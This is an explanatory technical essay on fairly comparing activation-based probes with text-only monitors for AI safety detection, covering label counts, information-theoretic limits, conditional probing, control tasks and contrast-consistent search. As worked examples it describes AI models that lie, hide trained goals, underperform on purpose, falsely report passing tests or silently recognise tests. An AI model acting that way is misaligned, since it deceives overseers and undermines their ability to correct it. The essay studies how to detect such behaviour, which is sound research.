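# Fair comparisons between white-box and black-box methods when access to labels differs

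## What white-box and black-box methods receive

In AI safety research, a detector is a program that scores text a language model has read or written for some property, such as whether an answer is a lie, a piece of code contains deliberate sabotage, a request is harmful, or a solution is wrong. Black-box detection methods use only the text that goes into the model and the text that comes out, while white-box methods use the numbers inside the model as it processes that text, or the model's weights, the fixed numbers that training produced.

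Many papers compare white-box and black-box methods and report that the white-box method performs better. Often, the white-box method was trained on hundreds or thousands of labelled examples, while the black-box method was a language model that was only asked for a verdict. Such a comparison changes both what the detector receives as input and how much it has learned about the task.

### Activations, output probabilities and levels of access

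A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It converts each token into a vector (a long list of numbers) and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer adds two updates to every token's vector, first from an attention step, which brings in information from other tokens, and then from a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) writes the vector after a given layer as the sum of the starting vector and everything the layers up to that point have added. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Its value at one layer and one token is a vector of activations, which white-box detectors usually take as input.

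A model produces many activations for each prompt. The models in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) have vectors of 3,584 to 5,120 numbers each, and the model in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) has 80 layers. In a model with vectors of 4,096 numbers, a 100-token prompt produces 409,600 activations at each layer.

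The model uses the activations from its last layer to compute a raw score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary, then converts the logits into probabilities. Software uses these probabilities to pick the next token, and the process repeats. Someone who has only the text sees the chosen tokens but not the activations or probabilities that led to them.

Black-box access means sending prompts and reading replies, including the model's written reasoning where the developer shows it. This is enough to ask the model follow-up questions, have another model judge a transcript, or train a classifier on the text.

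Grey-box access adds the output probabilities. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) uses them in a test called P(True), which shows the model a statement and asks whether it is correct (answer A) or incorrect (answer B). The score is p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). If the model gives A a probability of 0.6 and B a probability of 0.2, the score is 0.75, whereas the text would show only the letter A. The prompt also contained six examples, so the test was not fully zero-shot. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) points out that a confidence score needs only the probabilities a model already produces, whereas activation probing in that paper needed code to extract the activations, a step to compress them, a choice of layer and a trained classifier. However, probing provides a signal before the model has generated any tokens.

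White-box access gives an evaluator the model's activations and weights. With full access, the evaluator can read activations, change them during a run, and retrain the model towards an objective they design.

The terms for levels of access are not standard. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts written reasoning and "some activation patterns" as grey-box. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) puts written reasoning under black-box access, but also counts some activations as grey-box. For comparing detectors, it is cleaner to call a method white-box if it uses even one activation vector, and grey-box if it gets output probabilities but no activations.

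### A linear probe and its text-only rivals

The most common white-box detector is the probe, a small classifier trained on activations to predict a label. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) credits linear probes to Alain and Bengio in 2016.

1. Collect texts and label each one, say y = 1 for a harmful request and y = 0 for a harmless one.
2. Run every text through the model and record the activation vector h at one chosen layer and token. The model itself does not change.
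3. Find a weight vector w and an offset b so that p = sigmoid(w·h + b) predicts the labels. Here w·h multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results, and sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) squeezes the total into a probability between 0 and 1.
4. For a new text, run the model, record h at the same place and compute p.

Suppose a probe uses only two activations, and training gave w = (1.5, −0.5) and b = −1. If a new text produces h = (2.2, 0.6), then w·h + b = 3.3 − 0.3 − 1 = 2. Sigmoid(2) is about 0.88, so the probe estimates about an 88% chance that the request is harmful.

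The third step usually uses logistic regression, which chooses the w and b that make the observed labels most probable. This means minimising the sum of −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)] over the training texts, normally with a penalty on large weights. The resulting w gives a single direction in activation space, and Tsatsos notes that moving the activations at right angles to w does not change the score.

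Probe designs differ in how they combine tokens and how they find a direction. Tsatsos averages the activations over the last eight tokens of a prompt, while *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) uses only the last token. The basic linear probe in the Gemini paper scores every token and averages the scores, which for a linear probe is equivalent to averaging the activations first. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* uses the difference between the average activations of two contrasting classes as its direction, instead of logistic regression. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) includes more complex attention probes, which learn how much weight to give each token position.

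All of these need labels for training, selection and testing. Training labels are used to fit w and b. Selection labels are used to choose other settings, such as the layer; Tsatsos tried every layer and kept the one that did best on the labelled training prompts. Test labels must not be used for either purpose. A probe with 5,120 weights and 450 training texts can nearly always separate those texts perfectly, even with randomly assigned labels, so its accuracy on the training set is very weak evidence that it will work on new texts.

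The prompted monitor is the black-box detector that needs no labels. It is a language model that receives the text with an instruction such as "rate how likely it is that this reply is deceptive", and it relies on what it learned in its general training. According to METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), AI companies, third-party organisations and governments already use such monitors to track AI systems in training, evaluation and deployment.

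A text classifier, by contrast, learns from labelled examples. The simplest version turns each text into a list of word counts, gives rare words more weight than common ones (TF-IDF), and fits a logistic regression to the result. This is the probe's procedure with word counts in place of h. The most compute-intensive version fine-tunes a whole language model on the labelled texts, adjusting its weights until it predicts the labels. Both versions can use the same training set as the probe.

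### AUROC and recall at 1% false positives

Most of these papers report AUROC (some write AUC), which is the probability that a random positive case scores above a random negative one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For example, if three lies score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and four honest replies score 0.8, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, there are twelve pairs of one lie and one honest reply. The lie at 0.9 scores above all four honest replies, and the other two lies score above three each, so the AUROC is 10/12, or about 0.83.

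AUROC involves no threshold, but a monitor in use needs one, usually a strict one. If a service handles a million innocent conversations a day, a threshold that flags 1% of them produces 10,000 false alarms. Recall at 1% false positives is the share of positive cases that the detector catches at that threshold. With 1,000 honest replies and 100 lies, ten honest replies score above the threshold. If 60 lies also score above it, recall is 0.60.

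Two detectors can have the same AUROC but catch very different shares of lies at a 1% false positive rate. If a detector scores half of the lies above every honest reply and scatters the other half at random among the honest replies, its AUROC is 0.75 and it catches about half of the lies at that rate. If another detector scores every lie above the lowest three quarters of the honest replies and below the top quarter, its AUROC is also 0.75, but it catches none of the lies.

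### Gain from labels and gain from internals

Suppose a research group wants to detect lies and has 2,000 labelled replies for training. It tests three detectors on the same fresh replies.

| Detector | Input | Training labels | AUROC (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | Activations | 2,000 | 0.95 |
| Prompted monitor | Text | 0 | 0.85 |
| Text classifier | Text | 2,000 | 0.94 |

The last row shows that almost all of the 0.10 gain between the first two rows was available from the text. If the group published only the first two rows, readers would naturally conclude that the gain came from looking inside the model.

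Some notation makes the bookkeeping explicit. Let W(n) be the performance of a white-box method with n labels and B(n) the performance of a black-box method with n labels. The published advantage is W(n) − B(0), and it splits into two parts:

W(n) − B(0) = [B(n) − B(0)] + [W(n) − B(n)]

The first bracket is the gain from labels, or how much the black-box method improves when given the labels the white-box method had. The second is the gain from internals, or the white-box advantage that remains when both methods have the same labels. In the example, 0.10 = 0.09 + 0.01, so nine tenths of the advantage came from labels.

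The algebra is trivial because it only adds and subtracts B(n), but measuring B(n) is difficult. Using W(0), a white-box method without labels, is not an easy alternative, because a logistic-regression probe with no labels has no weight vector w and cannot score anything.

In *Confidence Without Cause* (2026), a probe predicts whether a language model is sensitive to shortcuts in physics problems. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.760, while a prompted monitor reached 0.480, slightly worse than guessing. A TF-IDF text classifier came within 0.11 of the probe. If we take that classifier as B(n), about 0.17 of the probe's 0.28 advantage over the monitor comes from labels. A grey-box baseline fitted on entropy, a measure of the model's uncertainty, came closer still, at 0.727. The probe's remaining lead of 0.033 has a 95% interval from −0.074 to +0.141, so with only 135 families of problems, we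 can't tell whether the probe was better at all.

The comparison also depends on the metric. The probe leads on AUROC, but when each detector's threshold flagged 10% of the negative cases, the probe missed 71.4% of the positive ones and the entropy baseline missed 64.3%. A split computed on one metric may therefore not hold on the other.

The gain from internals also depends on how good the text-based method is. Tsatsos trained probes and text classifiers on the same labelled prompts from XSTest, a test set whose safe prompts deliberately contain alarming words ("How can I kill a Python process?"). The probes led by 0.15 to 0.20 AUROC on XSTest. On an independent set of prompts, they led by 0.03 to 0.20, depending on the model. But the text classifiers all used counts of words or characters, which is about the weakest way to use text, and a fine-tuned language model might well have closed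 part of the gap. A measured W(n) − B(n) is best read as the gain over one text method on one test set.

*Telling FIBS* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work that direct comparisons of probes and black-box monitors have given mixed results. Developers are already using these results to decide which monitors to build, and *Loss of oversight* reports that linear probes are starting to appear in production systems. If nearly all of a probe's advantage comes from labels, a developer could get most of it by training a text classifier on the same data. The probe may still be the better choice because it needs very little extra computation once the model has processed a text.

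The stakes are higher for outside auditors, because they have to ask for access. Casper, Bucknall and Chan (2024) argued early on, in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, that auditors need access to a model's internals. Two years later, Brundage and colleagues found that evaluators rarely if ever receive it. Charnock and colleagues warn that white-box access carries the greatest security risk of any access level, because it makes a model easier to reverse engineer. Giving auditors labelled examples does not create this risk to the weights.

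Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) recommends that evaluators receive activations by default wherever they can reasonably suspect that a model is underperforming on purpose or recognises that it is being tested. Some of its reasons are unrelated to detectors, such as the need to alter activations in order to suppress a model's awareness of a test. In support of detectors that use activations, Apollo cites Anthropic's analysis of its model Mythos Preview. Probes built from contrasting sets of prompts, together with a tool that translates activations into words, found unspoken awareness of being tested at a rate of 6.5%, against 0.8% for awareness that the model put into words. Apollo gives no figure for a text classifier trained on the same prompts, so the size of B(n) in that case is unknown.

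## What activations can add to the text

A model computes its activations from the text it reads. With fixed weights, the same text gives the same activations, apart from small rounding differences. A probe is therefore a text classifier that runs the text through one particular model, records the activation vector h, and computes w·h + b. Anyone with the text, the weights of both the model and the probe, and enough computing power could reproduce the probe's score without being given the activations.

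### The data-processing inequality

Information theory turns this observation into a general limit. Let Y be the label and T all the text the model had read when it produced h. The entropy H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label in bits, so a reply that is equally likely to be a lie or honest carries one bit. H(Y|T) is the uncertainty that remains after the best possible reading of T. The mutual information I(Y;T) = H(Y) − H(Y|T) is the amount that reading T removes. According to the data-processing inequality, no computation on T can increase this amount, and h is the result of a computation on T:

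I(Y;h) ≤ I(Y;T)

So an ideal reader of the text does at least as well as any probe. The same holds for AUROC and recall, because any score computed from h can also be computed from T.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, used this argument against researchers who were probing BERT, an early language model, for knowledge of grammar. If different sentences always give different vectors, BERT's vectors hold exactly as much information about grammar as the sentences themselves, so probing cannot find any extra. They assumed that this condition holds. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, later proved it for the type of transformer behind today's chat models, with probability one over the random starting weights. In billions of comparisons on six models, they also found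 no two prompts with the same last-token vector, and they wrote an algorithm that recovers the exact prompt from one layer's activations. For models the proof covers, the inequality is therefore an equality, and activations hold exactly as much information as the text. The proof does not cover quantized models, whose numbers are coarsely rounded.

Real detectors are not ideal readers, though. On new texts, a detector's average loss in bits is the unavoidable uncertainty plus an excess e, which comes from having too few labels or too simple a classifier. For a text classifier the loss is H(Y|T) + e_T, and for a probe it is H(Y|h) + e_h. The probe's lead is the difference:

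lead = [H(Y|T) − H(Y|h)] + (e_T − e_h)

The inequality makes the bracket zero or negative. So with fixed weights and the full text, any lead a probe has comes entirely from the text classifier's larger excess.

The excess can be large enough to reverse a comparison. Pimentel and colleagues compared BERT's vectors with those of fastText, which gives each word the same vector in every sentence. In theory BERT's vectors can't be less informative, since they identify both the word and its context. But classifiers trained to predict parts of speech did better with BERT in only five of eleven languages. In Turkish, 0.36 bits of uncertainty about the part of speech remained with BERT and 0.23 with fastText. Pimentel and colleagues attributed the cases where BERT did worse to the difficulty of fitting the classifiers on finite training sets.

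When the answer is plainly in the text, a language model can score close to perfect without any labels. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, gave a language-model judge a true description of a conversation mixed with eight false ones that each changed one or two details. The judge covered 92 to 100% of the distance between an uninformed score and a perfect one when it read the conversation. It covered 12% for one target model and about 25% for the other when it instead read an English summary that another model had generated from a single activation. A trained probe might have recovered more than the summaries did, but it could have done at most slightly better than the judge reading the transcript.

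### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, replaced the ideal reader with a limited one. They start from a predictive family V, the set of prediction rules a reader is allowed to use, such as all logistic regressions. Each rule f takes an input x and gives a probability f[x](y) to each label y. The remaining uncertainty is the average loss of the best rule in the family:

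H_V(Y|X) = inf over f in V of E[−log f[x](y)]

Usable information, or V-information, is the reduction in this loss compared with having no input (∅):

I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y|∅) − H_V(Y|X)

This quantity is ordinary mutual information if V contains every possible rule, but if V is smaller, processing the data can increase it. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message. Someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it, so the encrypted and plain versions have the same mutual information with the message's topic. But a reader who can only apply ordinary language-processing rules gets almost nothing from the encrypted version and a lot from the plain one, so decryption creates usable information. *Data Checklist* (2024) notes that this does not break the data-processing inequality, because processing only makes existing information easier to use.

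In a simple equivalent for lie detection, a coding agent reports that its tests either passed or failed, and the test log in the same transcript shows what happened. All four combinations are equally common, and the report is a lie when it disagrees with the log. Let a = 1 if the agent reports a pass and b = 1 if the log shows one. Half of the reports are lies at either value of a, and the same is true of b. The best logistic regression on a and b therefore gives every transcript a probability of 1/2. Its loss is one bit, the same as with no input, so the usable information is zero even though the text shows whether each report is a lie.

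Now suppose that the model compares the report with the log as it reads, and that one activation is 1 when they disagree and 0 when they agree. The model has already made the comparison that the classifier could not make, so a logistic regression on that activation can bring the loss as close to zero as we like. The usable information is therefore one bit.

A text classifier that can represent the comparison would also get the full bit. Enlarging a predictive family can never raise H_V, because all the old rules are still available. A linear probe on a large model can use what the model computed up to that layer, while a classifier on word counts has only the counts. When the probe does better, much of its lead may therefore come from having some capable language model process the text. A cross-model probe can test whether that has to be the target model.

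V-information accounts for limits on computation better than limits on labels. Its definition uses the best rule in the family, however many labels it would take to find that rule. Xu and colleagues bound the error of an estimate made from N examples. The bound is larger for more complex families and typically shrinks with the square root of N, so halving it takes about four times as many labels. But two inputs can have the same V-information and need very different numbers of labels to reach it. A probe that needs 50 examples where a text classifier needs 5,000 has a practical advantage, which can be seen by measuring W(n) and B(n) at several values of n.

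### Conditional probing

The gain from internals, W(n) − B(n), compares two separate detectors, so it can hide what they would achieve together. Suppose a text classifier and a probe each catch 60 of 100 lies, and both catch 30 of the same ones. The difference in recall is zero, but together they catch 90, though with more false alarms unless they make the same ones.

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, designed a test for this situation. They train one classifier on a baseline's features with the activations appended, and another on the baseline's features with zeros in place of the activations. If t stands for the text features, the result is

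Perf([t; h]) − Perf([t; 0])

When performance means negative log loss, this estimates the conditional V-information:

I_V(h→Y|t) = H_V(Y|t) − H_V(Y|t,h)

Conditional probing measures only the information that activations add to the text features, without penalizing them for omitting what the text features already supply. Hewitt and colleagues applied it to ELMo, another early language model, with fixed word vectors as the baseline and parts of speech as the labels. ELMo's first contextual layer added 0.20 bits and its second 0.16 under simple subtraction, compared with 0.22 and 0.20 under conditional probing. The gap between the layers fell from 0.04 bits to 0.02, so about half of the second layer's apparent loss was information about the word itself that the baseline could have supplied.

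A developer deciding whether to add a probe to an existing text monitor needs the conditional V-information, because the text monitor will stay in place. The estimate can be poor when labels are scarce, since appending 5,000 activations gives a classifier 5,000 more inputs to overfit. The measured value can even be negative, although the true value never is. A version that combines only the probe's score with the text classifier's score needs far fewer labels, provided that both scores come from examples the detectors were not trained on.

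### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, addressed a different worry, that a flexible probe may learn a task on its own instead of reading it from the activations. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. Grammar does not help predict these tags, so a probe can only succeed by recognising words and memorising their tags. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on this control task.

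On English parts of speech, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a gap (called selectivity) of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. Its extra 0.1 points on the real task could easily have come from its greater capacity to memorise. Shrinking the network's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 points and lowered accuracy by 0.1 points.

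Barez and colleagues still present control tasks as the check on high probe accuracy, despite well-known criticism. Pimentel and colleagues point out that the best solution to a control task is a lookup table, and they see no reason to penalise memorisation when people also learn words by memorising them. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that a prompting-based probe scored 74.48% on random tags. That score would make it the least selective probe in the study, but the study's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper therefore questions whether the probe alone accounts for success on random tags or the model's representations also help.

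Control tasks have a more basic limitation for comparing probes with text classifiers, which is that they never involve a text classifier. If every harmful request in a dataset contains the word "explosive", a probe can have high accuracy and high selectivity, yet a search for that word would do just as well. Control tasks also transfer badly from words to whole transcripts. A word like "dog" appears in both the training and test sets, so a probe can benefit from memorising its tag, but each test transcript is new. If transcripts get random labels, every probe will score about 50% on the test set, so selectivity will be accuracy minus 50 percentage points.

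A selective probe also doesn't show that the model uses the information. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) removed a probe's direction from the activations of a small model and trained a new probe on what was left. The new probe's accuracy was 0.988, compared with 0.987 before the removal. A monitor can work well even if the model doesn't use the information the monitor reads, so this limitation matters more for explaining a model than for detecting its lies.

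### When the text does not settle the label

The data-processing inequality applies only if the text reader sees everything the model saw. Developers often hide a model's reasoning from outsiders, and an auditor may not have the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model. If the system prompt tells the model to conceal a fact, activations can carry traces of that instruction that don't appear in the visible conversation. The probe may then do better because it indirectly had access to more text. In the agent tests of *Telling FIBS*, for example, the text monitors read transcripts without the agent's reasoning or system prompt. Giving the text method the missing text, where possible, removes this difference.

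The inequality also assumes fixed weights. If the data come from several models, activations depend on both the text and the weights, so they can contain information about the weights that the text does not. In Denamganaï's formal treatment, activations can add information beyond the transcript only when the monitor lacks access to the weights, since with access it could compute the activations from the transcript. This matters whenever the right label for a text depends on which model wrote it.

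*Telling FIBS* separates two kinds of label on this basis. Its target is the knowing falsehood, a statement the model believes to be false (which may happen to be true, if the model is mistaken). There are three ways to establish the belief:

- The context contains clear evidence, such as a tool result that contradicts the model's statement.
- The model gives a different answer once the researchers remove some pressure or incentive and change as little else as possible.
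- The model's training must have instilled the belief, because the model could not otherwise have fitted its training data so well.

A falsehood is contextual if the context establishes the belief, and introspective otherwise. More generally, the text alone determines a contextual label, while an introspective label also depends on what the particular model believes or was trained to do. The paper adds a "pseudo-contextual" category for well-known facts, such as the capital of France, that we can assume any competent model believes. Contextual labels take much less work, because researchers can label a transcript once and reuse the label for every model they probe.

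Here is an example of an introspective label. A developer trains model A to secretly promote brand X and model B to secretly promote brand Y. Both models deny doing so. An auditor asks each model about both brands equally often.

| Model | Question | Reply | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Do you secretly promote X? | No | Lie |
| B | Do you secretly promote X? | No | Honest |
| A | Do you secretly promote Y? | No | Honest |
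| B | Do you secretly promote Y? | No | Lie |

When the two models' replies are pooled without the models' names, each question-and-answer pair is a lie half of the time. I(Y;T) is therefore 0, and a text reader gets an AUROC of 0.5, however capable it is and however many labels it has. The activations can differ between the two models, so I(Y;h) can be as high as one bit.

The last two rows matter because, with only the questions about X, a probe could get a perfect score by recognising which model was running, perhaps from some trivial side effect of training, without picking up anything about lying. With all four rows, the probe has to combine information about the model and the question, since neither is enough alone.

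### What labels teach about the target model

*Telling FIBS* describes introspective settings as ones "where black-box monitors fail by design". This is right for a monitor that reads one transcript and has no other information about the model, but too strong as a claim about black-box methods in general. The second method in the list above tests what a model believes by asking it again without the pressure, which requires only prompts and replies. Denamganaï likewise established whether a hint had caused a model's answer by running the model without the hint. An auditor who can query the model could do the same, though this would take extra runs.

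Labels can also supply the missing knowledge. Suppose the auditor trains a text classifier on labelled replies from model A only. In A's two rows, a denial about X is always a lie and a denial about Y is always honest. A word-count classifier can learn this from a few examples and will then score an AUROC of 1 on new replies from A to the same questions. The label is still introspective, but the weights are now fixed, so the data-processing inequality applies again and the text is enough to predict the label.

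A text classifier's gain from labels comes partly from learning what counts as a lie and partly from learning facts about the target model that no prompted monitor could get from the transcript. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, for monitors that read a model's written reasoning and predict a property of its final output. Their "information gap" is the monitor's error in predicting what the target model will output, and their "elicitation error" is its error in judging the property once it has the output. Adapting the monitor on samples from the target model shrinks the information gap, and using the target model as its own monitor removes it. They expect elicitation error to be the larger problem with current models. If that carries over to trained text classifiers, most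 of the gain from labels will usually come from learning the task, and knowledge of the target model will matter most for introspective labels.

A text classifier trained on model A's replies may not generalize far. If A also has a secret goal involving brand Z, and no labelled reply mentions Z, the classifier has no basis for judging whether A's denial of that goal is a lie. A probe might still detect the lie if A's activations have something in common across all its lies. If the developer retrains A so that it no longer promotes X, A's denial of promoting X becomes true, but the text classifier will keep flagging it until someone gives the classifier new labels. The probe's score can change immediately because A's weights have changed, but only a test on the retrained model can show whether the score has changed in the right direction.

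## Labels inside contrast pairs and probe training sets

We need to know how many labels a probe used to tell how much of its advantage over a black-box method comes from labels and how much from access to the model's internals. A logistic regression fitted to 2,000 annotated replies used at least 2,000 labels. The count is less obvious for methods that generate their own training examples. Researchers call some of these methods unsupervised, even though knowledge of the right answers can enter through the choice of examples, settings or the probe's sign.

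### Difference-of-means directions

The simplest way to find a direction in activation space is to sort the training activations into positive and negative cases, average each group, and subtract:

θ = μ₊ − μ₋

Suppose lies average (2.0, 0.5) on two activations and honest replies average (1.2, 0.9). The difference between these averages is θ = (0.8, −0.4), and the probe gives a new activation vector x the score θ·x. A reply with activations (1.8, 0.4) scores 1.28, which is above the midpoint's score of 1.00, so the probe classifies the reply as a lie.

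Subtracting one group's average activation from the other's involves no optimisation, so it looks less like training than logistic regression does. But it needs the same labels, because they determine which activations go into which average. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* describes a variant that scores θ·Σ⁻¹x, where θ is the difference between the averages, x is the activation being scored and Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. This gives less weight to directions in which activations vary a lot anyway. Both versions have an exact text counterpart, in which the word counts of each group are averaged and subtracted.

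### Instruction pairs

Instruction pairs replace annotation with a command to the model. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, built their probes as follows:

1. Take a short factual statement, such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth".
2. Insert it as the model's reply in two conversations. In one, the system prompt tells the model to pretend to be an honest person, and in the other a deceptive one.
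3. Record the activations over the reply, leaving out the last five tokens so that the probe can't simply learn whether the statement is true.
4. Fit a logistic regression that predicts which system prompt was present.

The instruction in the system prompt serves as the label, so no one has to annotate the data. It also makes it hard to train a text classifier on the same data. The replies are identical in both conditions, so a classifier given only the replies can't tell the conditions apart. A classifier that is also given the system prompt will learn to look for the word "deceptive", which won't help it detect a model that lies without being told to.

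The wording of the instructions in a prompt pair strongly affects how well a probe performs. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B with different prompt pairs, factual statements, layers and token choices. The prompt pair explained 70.6% of the variance in AUROC, compared with 2.7% for the layer and 2.5% for the statements. On Llama 3.3 70B, the prompt pair explained 71.0%. They conclude that these probes detect an intention to deceive rather than any particular content. A simpler interpretation is that the prompt pair defines the label, so changing the pair changes what the probe learns to detect.

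Someone then has to choose the contrast pair. Natarajan and colleagues had a language model write 57 pairs. Of these, 23 were based on a taxonomy of deception, including seven non-deceptive controls, and 34 varied the phrasing. The researchers compared the results from these pairs on ten deception datasets with those from the default pair, which comes from Apollo Research's deception probe.

| Probe | Labelled deception examples used | Mean AUROC |
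|---|---|---|
| Default pair | None | 0.689 |
| Pair with the best average | 150, from three of the datasets | 0.721 |
| Best taxonomy pair for each dataset | All the test labels | 0.797 |

The last row is an upper bound, since in practice nobody could pick a pair by its test score. Natarajan and colleagues also chose the best pair on one half of each dataset and tested it on the other half. That pair was again the best on the second half 45% of the time, against 6.25% by chance, so some of the improvement would remain if the pair were chosen without using test scores. Choosing it would still require labelled lies of the right kind. Ordinary probes trained on 80% of a dataset and tested on the rest reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets, which shows how much labels from the test distribution help.

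The largest improvement was on part of MASK, a benchmark that puts models under pressure to lie, where the default pair scored 0.374 and the best taxonomy pair scored 0.697. Because 0.374 is below chance, reversing the default probe's sign would have raised its score to 0.626. That change would have required only one bit of information about the test labels and produced more than three quarters of the improvement.

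### Contrast-consistent search

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed a way to fit a probe to yes-no questions without labels, called contrast-consistent search (CCS):

1. Turn each question into a contrast pair, such as x⁺ = "Are cats mammals? Yes" and x⁻ = "Are cats mammals? No".
2. Run both texts through the model and record their activations.
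3. Subtract the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation, and do the same for "No". This is meant to remove the effect of the final word itself.
4. Fit a linear probe p(x), with a sigmoid as before, that minimises the average over all pairs of L = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²
5. Answer "Yes" if ½[p(x⁺) + 1 − p(x⁻)] is above 0.5.

The first term of the loss is small when the two probabilities add up to one, as they should for a statement and its negation. A probe that always outputs 0.5 would minimise this term, but the second term penalises that output. With p(x⁺) = 0.9 and p(x⁻) = 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while two outputs of 0.5 give 0 + 0.25 = 0.25.

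Averaged over five models and ten datasets, CCS answered 71.2% of questions correctly. A grey-box baseline that compared the model's probabilities for the two answers got 67.2%. Logistic regression trained with labels on the same activations got 83.7%. CCS beat the baseline by 4 points, and using labels added another 12.5 points.

The loss contributed little. Burns and colleagues also took the difference between the two activations in each pair and found the direction along which these differences vary most (the top principal component), which scored 70.1%. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, credit Scott Emmons with pointing out that such simple methods were roughly 97 to 98% as effective as CCS, which suggests that much of CCS's accuracy came from the contrast pairs.

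Some algebra shows why the methods agree. Let s⁺ and s⁻ be the positions of a pair's two activations along some direction. Both average zero after the third step, so the variance of their difference is

Var(s⁺ − s⁻) = E[(s⁺)²] + E[(s⁻)²] − 2E[s⁺s⁻]

The first two terms are large when scores are extreme, which resembles the confidence that CCS rewards. The last term raises the variance when the two scores have opposite signs, which resembles the consistency that CCS also rewards. Maximizing the variance therefore favors directions similar to those CCS favors.

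An unlabeled contrast pair gives less information than a label, but it still specifies which property a method should look for. Someone who writes a pair about whether cats are mammals doesn't need to know the answer, but does know that exactly one of the two texts is true and that they differ in almost nothing else. Subtracting the model's activation on one text from its activation on the other therefore removes most of the information about topic, length and style.

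### Balanced labels and the choice of sign

Burns and colleagues balanced their datasets so that "Yes" was the right answer half the time, which required knowing the answers. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, explains why the balance matters. If "Yes" is nearly always right, the average "Yes" activation contains a lot of information about truth, which the third step subtracts.

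Suppose the value along the truth direction is +1 for true texts and −1 for false ones, and "Yes" is right for a fraction q of questions. After subtracting the "Yes" average from each "Yes" text and the "No" average from each "No" text, the difference between a question's "Yes" and "No" texts is 4(1 − q) when "Yes" is right and −4q when it is wrong. At q = 0.5, these differences are +2 and −2. At q = 0.9, they are +0.4 and −3.6, so nine tenths of the questions are close to zero, where a little noise can flip their sign. At q = 1, the difference is zero for every question.

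In the post's experiments, CCS lost considerable accuracy on a set of film reviews once the split between classes reached 20/80, and on another dataset at 10/90. Safety monitoring data is usually much more imbalanced, because most behaviour is harmless. The grey-box baseline in the original comparison also benefited from balanced classes. Burns and colleagues set its threshold so that it gave each answer half the time, which raised its accuracy from 62.8% to 67.2%.

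CCS also doesn't determine which end of its direction means "true". Burns and colleagues scored each probe both ways on the test set and kept the higher accuracy, although they describe a way to settle the sign without labels in principle. Keeping the higher score helps a probe that guesses at random only a little, raising its average accuracy on 400 test questions from 50% to about 52%. But it would turn an accuracy of 30% into 70%. Settling the sign would usually take only a handful of labelled examples, so a small amount of supervision can have a large effect on the reported accuracy.

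### Features more salient than truth

Farquhar and colleagues proved that a probe can minimize the CCS loss by tracking a property other than truth. If h is any yes-no property of the questions, such as whether a question mentions an animal, then a probe with p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h has zero loss, because the two probabilities add up to one and one of them is always zero. The property a probe finds in practice therefore depends on what is prominent in the activations.

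In their experiments on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, they added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to prompts about film reviews. Every unsupervised method's accuracy at classifying the reviews as positive or negative fell to 50%. Methods based on principal components or clustering separated the prompts by the added word instead, as did many runs of CCS. In a more realistic version, each prompt reported what a character called Alice thought of the review, and the methods predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment.

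*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) proposed grouping similar contrast pairs and subtracting the averages within each group. This can remove a distracting feature, but the most prominent remaining feature may not be truth either.

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of methods on features that could plausibly distract a model. They used correct and incorrect solutions to school maths problems, and some prompts mentioned that a character agreed with one of the solutions, chosen at random. This lowered most methods' accuracy by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation usually lowered it by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2.

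Another test used a set of political statements labeled for both factual correctness and political leaning. When the prompt asked about correctness, every method except some combinations of probes gave answers that matched political leaning better than correctness. The methods that failed included ones that only prompt the model and read its output probabilities, so the problem is the lack of labels specifying which feature is wanted, rather than the use of activations in particular.

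These results depended partly on two choices that can't be made without labels. Canavan and colleagues used the layer where CCS did best on the original maths problems, for which they had correct answers, and they picked each unsupervised probe's sign to maximise AUROC.

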